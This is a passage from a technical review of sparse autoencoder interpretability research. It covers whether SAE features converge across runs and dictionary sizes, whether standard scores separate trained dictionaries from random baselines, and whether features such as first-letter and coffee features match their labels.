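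The proof is easiest to follow when K is 2. Texts about trees and sidewalks fill out one plane, and texts about trees and dogs fill out another. The rival dictionary has only finitely many pairs of directions, and a finite number of lines can't cover a plane, so one of its pairs must span the first plane and another must span the second. The two planes meet along the direction for "tree", so the two pairs must share that direction. To show that a smaller rival needs at least 2K active features, Peng and colleagues prove that if it needed fewer, every atom could have its own partner in the rival dictionary, which would then be at least as large. They verified their theoretical results in Lean.

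Their "sidewalktree" example shows why the data must be rich. The invented word can replace "sidewalk" and "tree" only while sidewalks and trees appear together in fixed proportions. Once they vary independently, it needs a correction in almost every scene. "Sidewalktree", "nosidewalk" and "notree" can together describe any scene in at most two words, but "tree" and "sidewalk" can do the same with a vocabulary of two instead of three. Peng and colleagues see the same pressure toward efficient description in human languages, nearly all of which have words for things like rivers and knees. But people everywhere have knees and live near rivers, so it is hard to tell how much of this overlap comes from efficient description.

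Real text isn't rich in this sense, since "short" never occurs without "starts with S". Nor can anyone train a dictionary that is certain to have the right size. Peng and colleagues' second theorem, the *recovery principle*, deals with dictionaries that are too small and only approximately accurate. Let p be the probability that an atom is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these probabilities over all atoms except the m most common. A dictionary of m features whose error is within a constant factor of the best possible will contain every atom for which

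$$p \ge C\,T(m)$$

where C depends on neither m nor M. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks and rarer atoms pass the test. The theorem assumes that the dictionary allows exactly K active features, and that no atom always accompanies another. A third theorem covers families of one parent and two children, for which it recovers when each feature fires but not its direction.

If the i-th most common atom has a probability proportional to 1/i², then T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m, and the guarantee covers a number of atoms proportional to √m. Making the dictionary four times larger would double the number of guaranteed atoms but halve their share of the dictionary. Peng and colleagues call these guarantees fairly weak and report that simulated SAEs recover many more atoms. The constants are also so extreme that, for K = 32, a key step of the proof applies only if the average squared error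 on a given combination of atoms is below 10⁻²⁹⁰⁰. The theorem therefore gives a reason to look for a growing common core of features, but it doesn't predict the size of that core in any real SAE.

### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on Google's gemini-embedding-2 and NVIDIA's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They used about 90 million texts and trained TopK SAEs in nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 features, with k rising from 32 to 128.

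If larger dictionaries add to the same list of atoms, features in a small dictionary should reappear in all the larger ones. In the 4,096-feature dictionaries, 72.6% of Gemini's directions and 69.4% of Nemotron's had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each of the five larger dictionaries. Matching features by when they fire, rather than by direction, gave 59.7% and 66.4%. Only 59.2% of the directions in the smallest Gemini dictionary persisted, which could mean that very small dictionaries have to blend atoms together.

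Dictionaries trained on different data should also share the atoms that occur often in both data sets. With five data sets and 16,384 features, between 26% and 59% of directions had a match in the dictionary from another data set. For comparison, Peng and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most. At most 15% of its directions matched, with a median of 1%. PCA is a fairly weak baseline, because its directions have to be perpendicular and can shift a great deal when the data change. Comparing with the centres of clusters, say, would have been a harder test. But the result does show that similar data alone don't make every method produce similar directions.

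The theory's most surprising prediction is that a parent feature lost to feature splitting as a dictionary grows should return when the dictionary grows further. Peng and colleagues looked for features that matched the first letters of words, the locations of cities and the classification of species. On average, the two largest dictionaries were best at recovering features at every level of these hierarchies. As an example, the table shows how often the Gemini dictionaries' best feature for words starting with "a" fired on words with four particular beginnings.

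| Dictionary size | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" covered most of the words that the general feature missed, and each of their directions included part of the direction for "a". This is the same pattern as the merged dictionary in the earlier example, but in a real model. In the largest dictionary, the general feature covered these words again.

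However, the dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries the same k as the largest. Splitting may therefore come mainly from allowing too few active features rather than from dictionary size. That fits the earlier account of absorption in TopK SAEs, since freeing one of the k places gains little when k is large.

Peng and colleagues also explain features with several unrelated meanings as "molecules", or mixtures of atoms. One feature in the 4,096-feature Gemini dictionary fires on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. They rebuilt its direction from 17 features of the largest dictionary, with a squared error of about 5%. These 17 features seem to have clearer meanings.

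Leask and colleagues had expressed the features of a large dictionary as sums of more general ones and concluded that the large dictionary contained the compounds. Peng and colleagues expressed a small dictionary's feature as a sum of large-dictionary features and concluded that the small dictionary contained the compounds. Both may be right about their own SAEs, since Leask and colleagues' dictionaries had only about 40 active features at every size, which would be too few for the larger ones under the atomic theory. But a successful decomposition doesn't show which dictionary contains the atoms, because "cat" and "car" can be rebuilt from their sum and difference as easily as the sum and difference can be built from "cat" and "car".

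### How far the findings conflict

The reported levels of agreement vary widely, partly because they come from different comparisons. All the figures below are for pairs of runs with the same number of features.

| Source | Model | Features | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | encoder and decoder cosines of at least 0.7 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | the same | 30% |
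| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 small | several sizes | decoder cosine above 0.7 | 94% |
| *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* | GPT-2 | 16,384 | decoder cosine of at least 0.7 | 75% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 16,384 | average cosine | 0.80 |
| Peng and colleagues | gemini-embedding-2 | 4,096 | decoder cosine of at least 0.7 | 87% |
| Peng and colleagues | gemini-embedding-2 | 32,768 | the same | 54.5% |

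Peng and colleagues also find that the share of matching features falls as dictionaries grow, but the number of matches rises, from 470 with 512 features to 3,564 with 4,096 and 17,856 with 32,768. Paulo and Belrose infer from the falling share that SAEs diverge with scale, while Peng and colleagues point to a growing core of shared features. Both descriptions fit the results, because larger dictionaries contain more features that match and also many more that don't.

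Runs differ mainly in the features that fire rarely. In the 96 runs of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The stable ones fired on 0.44% of tokens on average and the unstable ones on 0.18%. To allow for this difference, the experimenters switched off four times as many unstable features as stable ones, but losing the stable ones still did much more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions. Word fragments were mentioned in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features, compared with 11% for stable ones. Peng and colleagues likewise found that common features were more likely to persist across sizes and data sets, as the recovery principle predicts.

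Frequency is only part of the explanation. Paulo and Belrose found a significant number of orphans that fired more often than features shared by all their runs. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested how well statistics from a single run could predict which features would recur. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, frequency alone scored 0.61, while six statistics together scored 0.87. One of the six, a measure of how crowded a feature's surroundings are, scored higher alone than frequency did.

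The choice of k makes a large difference. In the same work, after a billion training tokens, about 64% of features were stable with k = 64, 56% with k = 128 and almost none with k = 256. Raising k from 32 to 128 also reduced the persistence of Peng and colleagues' 4,096-feature Gemini dictionary from 72.6% to 58.7%, even though it eliminated the splitting of "a". On the atomic theory, there is a correct K, and a higher or lower value does harm. But nobody knows K for a real model, so when features fail to converge, a defender can blame the wrong k or a dictionary that is still too small. The theory would be easier to test if researchers could estimate K independently.

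Rules for counting shared features also vary. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses three, ranging from the average cosine with the nearest feature to Paulo and Belrose's strict test. The method of pairing seems to matter little, since Paulo and Belrose got nearly the same share when they took each feature's nearest neighbour. The threshold matters more. Two random directions in hundreds of dimensions almost never have a cosine of 0.7, so these matches aren't due to chance, but the matched directions can still be 45 degrees apart. The directions for "short" in the tilted and merged dictionaries are each exactly 45 degrees from the one in the plain dictionary, so they pass with a cosine of 0.707, and their encoder directions pass too. By the usual test, all the features of the tilted and merged dictionaries therefore count as shared with the plain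 one, although the merged dictionary has no feature that fires on every word starting with S.

Finally, Peng and colleagues studied embedding models, whereas most of the evidence against convergence comes from the inner layers of language models. An embedding summarises a whole text in one vector, but a language model has separate activations for each token and must represent spelling and punctuation to predict the next one. Fragments of words are common among the unstable features, so embeddings may contain less of what runs disagree on. The 75% for GPT-2 suggests that language models also have a large set of stable features. But none of these studies tested whether features lost to splitting return in a language model's inner layers, and Peng and colleagues suggest studying those layers next.

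### Why agreement doesn't prove correctness

A method can't reliably find the one right set of features if it finds a different set each time. When 70% of the features change with the seed, the network can't be what determines them, because it was the same in both runs. This shows that the method is unreliable, but a feature found in only one run may still be a real network variable that the other run missed.

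Agreement, however, is easy to produce without finding anything, simply by using the same seed every time. Paulo and Belrose learned that the SAEs in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, were all trained with the same seed, and they suspected that this had helped another group to match features between neighbouring layers. PCA needs no seed and gives the same directions, apart from their signs, every time it is run on the same data, but hardly any of its directions survived a change of data in Peng and colleagues' test.

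A training objective that favours a particular mistake is more worrying. On Chanin and colleagues' artificial data, for example, a perfect optimiser would produce the merged dictionary on every run, so better training would only make the error more consistent. Paulo and Belrose report that longer training brought their runs closer together, but they also cite a benchmark in which longer training increased absorption. Song and colleagues themselves warn that consistency is no substitute for faithfulness to the model.

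Changing the dictionary size or the data between runs is a better test than changing the seed, because errors that depend on size or data then show up as disagreements. The missing "a" feature showed up this way when Peng and colleagues compared dictionary sizes. Persistence across six sizes is therefore stronger evidence than the same level of agreement between two seeds.

Dictionaries of different sizes could agree and still share an error. In the largest Gemini dictionary, Peng and colleagues found a chain of features running from "Food" through "Cheese" to "Cheddar". Under their identity relating parent and child features, the data do not determine how much of the "Cheese" direction to subtract from the "Cheddar" direction. If training settles on the same amount each time, dictionaries of every size will agree on the "Cheddar" direction anyway. Raising that feature would then push an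 embedding away from "Cheese".

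## Whether standard scores can tell learned features from arbitrary ones

Researchers seldom check a dictionary by training it a second time. More often they report its scores on a few standard tests and treat good scores as evidence that its features are really in the network. We can check that inference by running the same tests on a dictionary deliberately made partly arbitrary. If it scores as well as a trained one, the scores are poor evidence that the trained dictionary's features are really in the network.

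### The standard scores

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features. The announcement of *SAEBench*, the most widely used collection of tests for SAEs, describes this as the core difficulty in telling whether a new design is better. Researchers use indirect measures instead, four of which are common.

*Explained variance* measures reconstruction:

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\mathbb{E}[x]\|^2}$$

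It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that is no better than always guessing the average activation vector.

The *interpretability score* comes from automated labelling. In a common version, a language model uses a feature's description to predict which new passages activate the feature, and random guessing would be right half the time.

For *sparse probing*, researchers choose a concept, such as the language of a text, and find the feature whose activity differs most between texts with and without that concept. They then train a simple classifier to detect the concept from that feature alone, or from the few features that differ most. The score is the classifier's accuracy, and guessing also scores 0.5 on this test.

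*Causal editing* tests what features do. In the RAVEL benchmark, the tester replaces some of the feature activities for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", aiming to make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The score averages how often the intended attribute changes and how often the others stay the same. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would never change the intended attribute and never disturb the others.

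Explained variance and L0 together measure internal coherence. Interpretability and probing measure a match with concepts, and editing measures an effect on the network. But interpretability and probing depend only on when features fire, so the plain and tilted dictionaries for "starts with S" and "short" get identical scores. Swapping the directions of two features, so that the one that fires on coffee adds the direction for horses, wouldn't change either score. Absorption also lowers probing scores only slightly. If "short" makes up a fifth of the S words, the merged dictionary's best feature still detects "starts with S" with 90% accuracy on a balanced test, and a probe with two features detects it perfectly.

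### Recovering known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation vector by adding up about 20 of them, with strengths mostly near 1. The SAEs had the same number of features and the same L0 as the data. A true feature counted as recovered if some dictionary direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

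They compared TopK with three other designs. BatchTopK fixes only the average number of active features over a batch of inputs. JumpReLU learns a firing threshold for each feature. A Matryoshka SAE has nested parts that must each rebuild the activations without the rest, which encourages it to learn general features first.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK and JumpReLU each recovered 3 out of 3,200, and Matryoshka recovered one. When some features were thousands of times more common than others, which is closer to real language, TopK recovered 43% and the other three recovered between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. BatchTopK and JumpReLU still explained 71% of the variance.

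TopK found nearly everything (99.9%) when the features were equally frequent, so the data do determine the features in that case, even though 20 are active at once and mutual coherence can guarantee a unique code only up to 5. The failure also differs from absorption, where the merged dictionary had a lower loss than the true one. Here the true dictionary, with the right codes, would explain 100% of the variance, while BatchTopK and JumpReLU stopped at 67%.

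TopK's success may not carry over to real models, where the right k is unknown. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, reports another artificial test, this one with 128 true features. TopK recovered 98.4% of them with k = 20 but only 23.4% with k = 50.

The features in Korznikov and colleagues' data also occur independently of one another. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) ran a more realistic test in *SynthSAEBench*. They put 16,384 features into 768 dimensions, arranged many of them in parent-child hierarchies, and added correlations between features. Their SAEs had only 4,096 features, because dictionaries for language models are probably too small as well. They measured recovery partly by F1, which is high only if a dictionary feature fires on most of the true feature's occurrences and on little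 else. The best SAE design, Matryoshka, reached about 0.88, while linear classifiers trained with the correct answers averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The activations therefore contained information that a linear classifier could read but the SAEs failed to extract.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is in the SAEs and not in the linear representation hypothesis. Their results show that SAEs can fail when the hypothesis is true. But the artificial data satisfy the hypothesis by construction, so the results can't show that it is true of language models.

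In the same benchmark, *matching pursuit* SAEs explained the most variance but recovered features poorly. These SAEs pick features one at a time, each time subtracting what the chosen feature explains. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, the matching pursuit SAEs explained even more variance but recovered features even less well, apparently by using accidental overlaps between directions. Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best despite poor reconstruction.

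Korznikov and colleagues got a different ranking on this benchmark. Among their four designs, those that explained more variance generally recovered more, and Matryoshka came last on both. They used different training settings and a different measure of recovery, which may explain the reversal. But if the relationship between reconstruction and recovery can reverse, a ranking by explained variance is weak evidence about which dictionary is closer to the true features.

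### Dictionaries with random parts

On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with SAEs that had some parts fixed at or near random values. They used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, and dictionaries of 73,728 features. The table gives their results for the BatchTopK design with about 160 features active.

| Dictionary | What training could change | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
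|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | everything | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | the encoder, and directions within a cosine of 0.8 of a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | the encoder only | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | directions and firing thresholds | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen dictionary scored 0.88 on interpretability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Many of the soft-frozen features had sensible descriptions, such as "words expressing kindness". With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

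Korznikov and colleagues summarise the comparison between their baselines and the trained dictionary as 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. The 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen decoder. The 0.87 is presumably the soft-frozen decoder's as well, though the detailed results give 0.88. No single baseline stays close to the trained dictionary on all three measures. The soft-frozen decoder scores 0.66 on probing, and the frozen decoder's 0.55 on editing is only a little better than doing nothing.

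Some of the gaps are also too small to interpret. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran each SAEBench test five times on one SAE for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, changing only the test's random seed. He calculated that two single results for one-feature probing must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap between 0.72 and 0.69 is smaller, so it doesn't show whether training helps. For five-feature probing, the threshold is 0.012, and the trained dictionary leads the frozen decoder by 0.05. These thresholds are rough guides because they come from a different SAE, but they suggest that five-feature probing detects a benefit from training.

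The editing results don't extend well to other layers and models. In layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B and in Llama 3 8B, every dictionary, including the fully trained ones, scored between 0.48 and 0.53. The scores are similar mostly because editing with any of these dictionaries doesn't work much better than an edit that does nothing.

### How random the baselines are

The frozen-decoder model has random directions but a fully trained encoder. The interpretability and probing scores depend only on when features fire, so training could improve everything they measure. The directions weren't arbitrary either, because Korznikov and colleagues drew them to match the spread of the real activations, which favours directions along which the activations vary a lot. With directions drawn uniformly instead, explained variance fell from 0.57 to 0.43.

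For interpretability and probing, the frozen encoder is the fairer baseline, because random numbers largely determine what each feature responds to. It is clearly less interpretable than the trained dictionary. Its probing score of 0.64 is still well above guessing, and Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of random features, some will line up with a concept by chance.

The soft-frozen decoder is the most impressive baseline and the least random. A direction w of length one that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its random start r has the form

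$$w = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where u is perpendicular to r and training can choose it freely. The squares of 0.8 and 0.6 are 0.64 and 0.36, so 36% of the direction's squared length is open to learning. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any soft-frozen direction being able to point exactly at a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. But nearly every soft-frozen direction can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with that feature. By comparison, the best of 73,728 evenly drawn random directions would typically reach only about 0.09.

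Learned parts can also add up while random parts partly cancel. Suppose 16 features of length 1 fire at strength 1, and each has a learned part of length 0.6 along the same concept's direction and a random part of length 0.8. Their sum extends 16 × 0.6 = 9.6 along the concept's direction. The random parts are nearly perpendicular to one another, so their sum has a length of only about 0.8 × √16 = 3.2. The concept then accounts for 90% of the squared length of the total, compared with 36% for each feature. Soft-frozen dictionaries could use what they have learned in this way to reconstruct and edit well, but nobody has shown that they do.

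So the result shows that features can score well while pointing about 53 degrees away from where unrestricted training might have taken them, if that target is nearly perpendicular to their random start. It doesn't show that random features are as good as learned ones, but it is still a serious problem for anyone who treats the decoder's columns as the network's own directions.

Ordinary SAEs may be closer to this baseline than their users assume. Korznikov and colleagues chose the limit of 0.8 after watching a JumpReLU SAE train without any restriction. After 5% of the training steps, it explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its directions had barely moved from their random starting points. They call this *lazy training*. If it is common, it could help explain why runs with different seeds often end up with different features.

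### Dictionaries for untrained networks

Another way to build a null test is to train the SAE normally but randomise the network it is trained on. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs with k = 32 on the trained networks and on three random versions of each. One version was the network before training. In the other two, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers with the same mean and variance, either throughout the network or everywhere except the *embeddings*, the vectors that represent each token at the input and output.

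The control used the trained weights but gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred, so the word "coffee" entered the network as a different vector each time.

A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then judged whether passages had the right tokens marked as activating each feature. The score is the chance that the judge ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing would score 0.5. For the largest Pythia model, scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the control scored close to 0.5. Explained variance was also broadly similar for the trained and randomised networks. In the smallest models, the randomised networks had lower interpretability scores, and the gap narrowed as models grew.

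A high interpretability score therefore doesn't show that a feature comes from what the network has learned. Suppose a feature in an untrained network fires on the token "coffee". The label "the word coffee" is accurate, and on the simplest version of the correspondence account the feature may represent the word, since it carries information about it. But the network hasn't been trained to use that information. A test that doesn't distinguish this feature from a trained network's coffee feature can't support the use account.

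### How structure survives random weights

Text is already sparse, because any one passage contains few of the words and topics that a language has. Suppose the input vectors are x = Dz, where z is a sparse code, and a layer multiplies them by a random matrix W. Then

$$Wx = (WD)\,z.$$

The directions have changed from D to WD, but the code is the same. If an SAE finds the new directions, its features will fire on the same texts as before and get the same labels, even though W is random.

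Real networks also contain non-linear steps, for which the identity fails. Heap and colleagues tried a small example in which three sparse features share two dimensions. The inputs, plotted as points, form one arm for each feature. After the points had passed through a random two-layer network, the arms were still visible and fewer points lay between them, so the network seemed to have sharpened the sparse structure.

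Random networks may even create some of that structure. When Heap and colleagues fed Gaussian noise through such a network, SAEs could describe the output almost as sparsely as the output for structured inputs. The researchers leave open whether the structure a network preserves or the structure it adds matters more in language models. But sparse structure alone isn't enough for interpretable features. In the control, which lacked consistent token vectors, even trained weights gave labels that were no better than guesses.

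Features in trained and randomised networks do differ in what they respond to. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely a feature's activity was spread over tokens. Activity on a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and activity spread evenly over eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In randomised networks it was generally lower and didn't rise in the same way, so most of their features seem to track one or a few tokens. But entropy alone doesn't measure meaning, since it was consistently high in the control, where the features meant nothing.

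Heap and colleagues cite a contrasting result from chess: Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess networks than from random ones. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, needn't correspond to a sparse pattern in the input. A random network can pass on the word "coffee", but it is unlikely to detect such an attack. Concepts that take computation to detect are therefore better test cases than those a single token reveals.

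### Better tests

*Spurious correlation removal*, another standard score, is not a reliable alternative. Researchers train a classifier on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are male, then switch off the features most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. Chanin tested the score on artificial data and included a perfect dictionary made from the true features and their true activities. Eleven of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the perfect dictionary. When he switched off 500 features instead of the usual 10, dictionaries that recovered the true features better tended to score worse, with a rank correlation of −0.64. On Gemma 2 2B, the 500-feature score also fell as SAEs trained for longer.

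Sparse probing tracked true recovery better, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 for concepts that involved features the dictionary could be expected to contain. But with 16 features per probe, almost every SAE was more than 99% accurate on single features, while the average cosine between dictionary directions and true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The score can identify a poor dictionary but can't distinguish a fairly good one from a very good one. Reconstruction error distinguished SAEs most clearly in Chanin's tests, but it gives the least information about meaning of the standard measurements.

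Several proposals would report each score against a random baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a 2025 paper by that title, sets this out as a hypothesis test. Researchers apply the same method to B randomised networks and compute

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random scores at least as high as the real one}}{B + 1}.$$

If none of 19 randomised networks scores as high as the trained one, p is 1/20, or 0.05. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training their three frozen baselines alongside any new SAE design and looking at the gap on each score separately instead of giving a single verdict.

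Stability might identify a soft-frozen dictionary that passes the other tests. Suppose two such dictionaries start from different seeds, and each has a direction that is as close as it can get to the same concept. The two directions share only their learned parts, so their cosine is about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, far below the usual threshold of 0.7. Stability scores need a random baseline too. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* describes SAEs trained with limited computing power whose reconstruction seemed to have converged, but the similarity of their directions across seeds was within 1.5% of that of random dictionaries.

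Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that these baselines test different things. Beating a frozen dictionary is evidence that training the SAE achieved something, and beating a randomised network is evidence that training the network did. Failing to beat them is more a reason to doubt the score than to doubt the feature. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may capture more from trained networks than from random ones, and a feature with an unimpressive score may still be a network variable.

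The plain, tilted and merged dictionaries would all easily outscore a random set of directions, so passing such a test doesn't show which dictionary is right either.

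## Whether dictionary features match the concepts they are named after

Beating a random baseline doesn't show that a feature labelled "coffee" is about coffee. To test that, researchers need a list of concepts chosen before they look at the dictionary, so they have mostly used small tasks in which the relevant concepts are clear.

### A task with known concepts

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) uses a task that GPT-2 small can do. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier researchers had worked out roughly how it does this. Some parts of the network detect the repeated name and its position, and later parts use this information to copy the other name instead. So three attributes matter: the answer (Mary), the repeated name (John)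 and which of the two comes first. These attributes are unusually good for testing the correspondence account because they come from experiments on the network's own computation.

Makelov and colleagues built a *supervised* dictionary, in which every feature has its name from the start. The feature for the answer "Mary" is a difference between two averages:

$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{the answer is Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a]$$

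where a is the activation vector. They rebuild each activation as the overall average plus three features, one for each attribute. They then used this dictionary as a standard for SAEs, some of which they had trained only on sentences of this kind and others on general web text.

The first test, of approximation, replaced the activations at key points in the network with a dictionary's reconstructions and measured how much higher the model still scored "Mary" than "John". A reverse test removed the reconstruction, keeping only the average activation and the reconstruction error, to see whether that gap disappeared. SAEs trained on the task did well in both directions, but SAEs trained on web text did not.

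The second test was whether editing features could control the model's prediction. To change the answer from Mary to another name, they removed one feature and added another. An edit succeeded if the model then made the same prediction as it did with activations from a sentence that contained the other name. They didn't require an SAE's features to correspond one-to-one with the attributes, so an SAE with a separate feature for every combination of names and order, about 100,000 in all, could pass by replacing the whole activation. To catch this, they also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed.

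SAEs with the standard sparsity penalty were much worse at this than the supervised dictionary. TopK SAEs came close, especially when Makelov and colleagues chose the features that worked best for each edit instead of those that best matched the attribute. An SAE with its decoder frozen at random values did significantly worse, so training the decoder's directions helped.

The third test, interpretation, matched each SAE feature with the description that fitted it best. The candidates were the attributes, combinations of them, and alternatives such as "the answer is Mary or Anna". Many features had an F1 score above 0.8, which means that the description holds in at least two thirds of the cases where the feature fires, and the feature fires in at least two thirds of the cases that fit the description. However, allowing alternatives makes a high score easier to get.

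The failures are more informative because the dictionaries mostly missed the repeated name, a variable the network was using. One attention head uses both names to decide which words to draw on, and removing either name's features changed the model's preference by about the same amount. Yet across a wide range of settings, SAEs found reasonably accurate features for up to 85% of the answers and at most 10% of the repeated names. The features for the answers were slightly larger, and when Makelov and colleagues shrank them, SAEs found more of the repeated names.

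The SAEs also split the order of the names, which has only two values, into ten or more features. Each fired on a small group of sentences with nothing obvious in common. Makelov and colleagues don't necessarily count this as a failure, since a two-way attribute may not belong to the best sparse description of the model's states. But they created artificial data with two clusters and showed that an SAE with many suitably random features could reach a lower loss than one with the two correct features. So splitting can happen even when the data contains only a two-way distinction.

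On another task, which involved comparing years, swapping two features of an SAE trained on data from the task produced the right prediction 90% of the time, compared with 38% without an edit. But on a third task, with SAEs trained on a small model's general training data, swapping as many as eight features didn't match the full effect of the supervised dictionary. Researchers usually train dictionaries on general text, so the weaker results are more relevant to most uses.

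### First letters

Spelling is another task with an obvious list of concepts. In 2024, Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "dog has the first letter:" and trained a linear probe to recognise each letter from the activations. They compared each probe with the most similar feature in a large collection of public SAEs. No SAE matched the probes. In very sparse SAEs, the letter features were usually right when they fired but missed many words. In denser SAEs, they fired on most of the right words but also on many others.

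One feature for "starts with S" had an F1 score of 0.81 but didn't fire on "short". A feature for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction overlapped with the "starts with S" probe about a fifth as much as the first feature's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". Switching it off had a large effect on the model's spelling of "short". The effect was no longer significant when Chanin and colleagues removed the part of its direction that lay along the probe before switching it off. So the network uses "starts with S" when it spells "short", even though the "starts with S" feature doesn't fire.

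To measure how often such absorption happens, they defined a rate for each letter:

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{words whose first letter another feature has absorbed}}{\text{words that the probe classifies correctly}}$$

A word counts as absorbed only if none of the main features for its letter fire and a single other feature, aligned with the probe, has by far the largest effect on the spelling. The absorption rate varies with the dictionary, and it rose as dictionaries became larger and sparser. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including TopK SAEs and SAEs for two other language models. They think their measure underestimates absorption because it leaves out cases in which several features share the absorbed letter or the main feature fires weakly.

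The original measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to a later position in the text. *SAEBench* uses a revised version that compares the features' contributions along the probe direction without switching any features off. This works in later layers but does not directly show that the network uses what another feature has absorbed. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the measure from letters to families of concepts and also counts partial absorption. Absorption does not always persist as dictionaries grow, since parent features reappeared in the largest dictionaries for the Gemini embedding model.

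Some mismatches are harmless. One SAE had separate features for lowercase "l" and uppercase "L", which together cover the letter. If a network represents the two cases separately, no single feature should match "starts with L". Chanin allows for this in his 2026 audit of SAE tests by including concepts that combine several true features.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, found a larger mismatch. They applied 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B to about 169,000 tokens. For each letter, they took the narrowest feature that fired on at least 70% of the tokens starting with it. Only 5% of these features closely matched their letter. The feature for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", and the features tended to fire on tokens with the letter in second place. Zhang and colleagues describe what the SAEs learned as roughly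 "the letter near the start". Even that description is approximate. A rule that described the "b" feature scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but its F1 score on the whole vocabulary was only 0.55.

Zhang and colleagues also question whether absorption always involves a parent and a child. In one TopK SAE, the feature for "s" missed 682 tokens that start with "s", and 306 of these activated a feature for the fragment "st". That feature also fired on "estanding", so it wasn't simply a narrower version of "starts with S". On average, about half the tokens that activated an absorbing feature didn't start with the letter. They suggest that absorption can be an overlap between two of the model's own concepts.

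That goes beyond their evidence, which concerns when SAE features fire, not what the network does with them. The 70% requirement also rules out the accurate but narrow letter features that sparse SAEs tend to learn. In TopK SAEs, they found that the main letter feature usually had a positive value on the missed tokens but was set to zero because k other features were stronger. These misses look more like a consequence of the SAE's design than a fact about the network's concepts.

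### Coffee features in Llama 3.1

Most labels have no probe or earlier study to compare them with. Ronge and colleagues tested such labels on Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs with 32,768 features for each of its 32 layers. By their standard, a feature represents a concept if it fires on instances of the concept and if changing the feature changes the concept's role in the output.

Some features met this standard. A layer 18 feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" fired on passages about coffee in English, German and Japanese. Without steering, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita. When Ronge and colleagues increased the feature's activation, the model wrote about coffee instead. Steering also worked with a more abstract feature for regret and sadness, turning a cheerful sentence about summer into a complaint about the beach.

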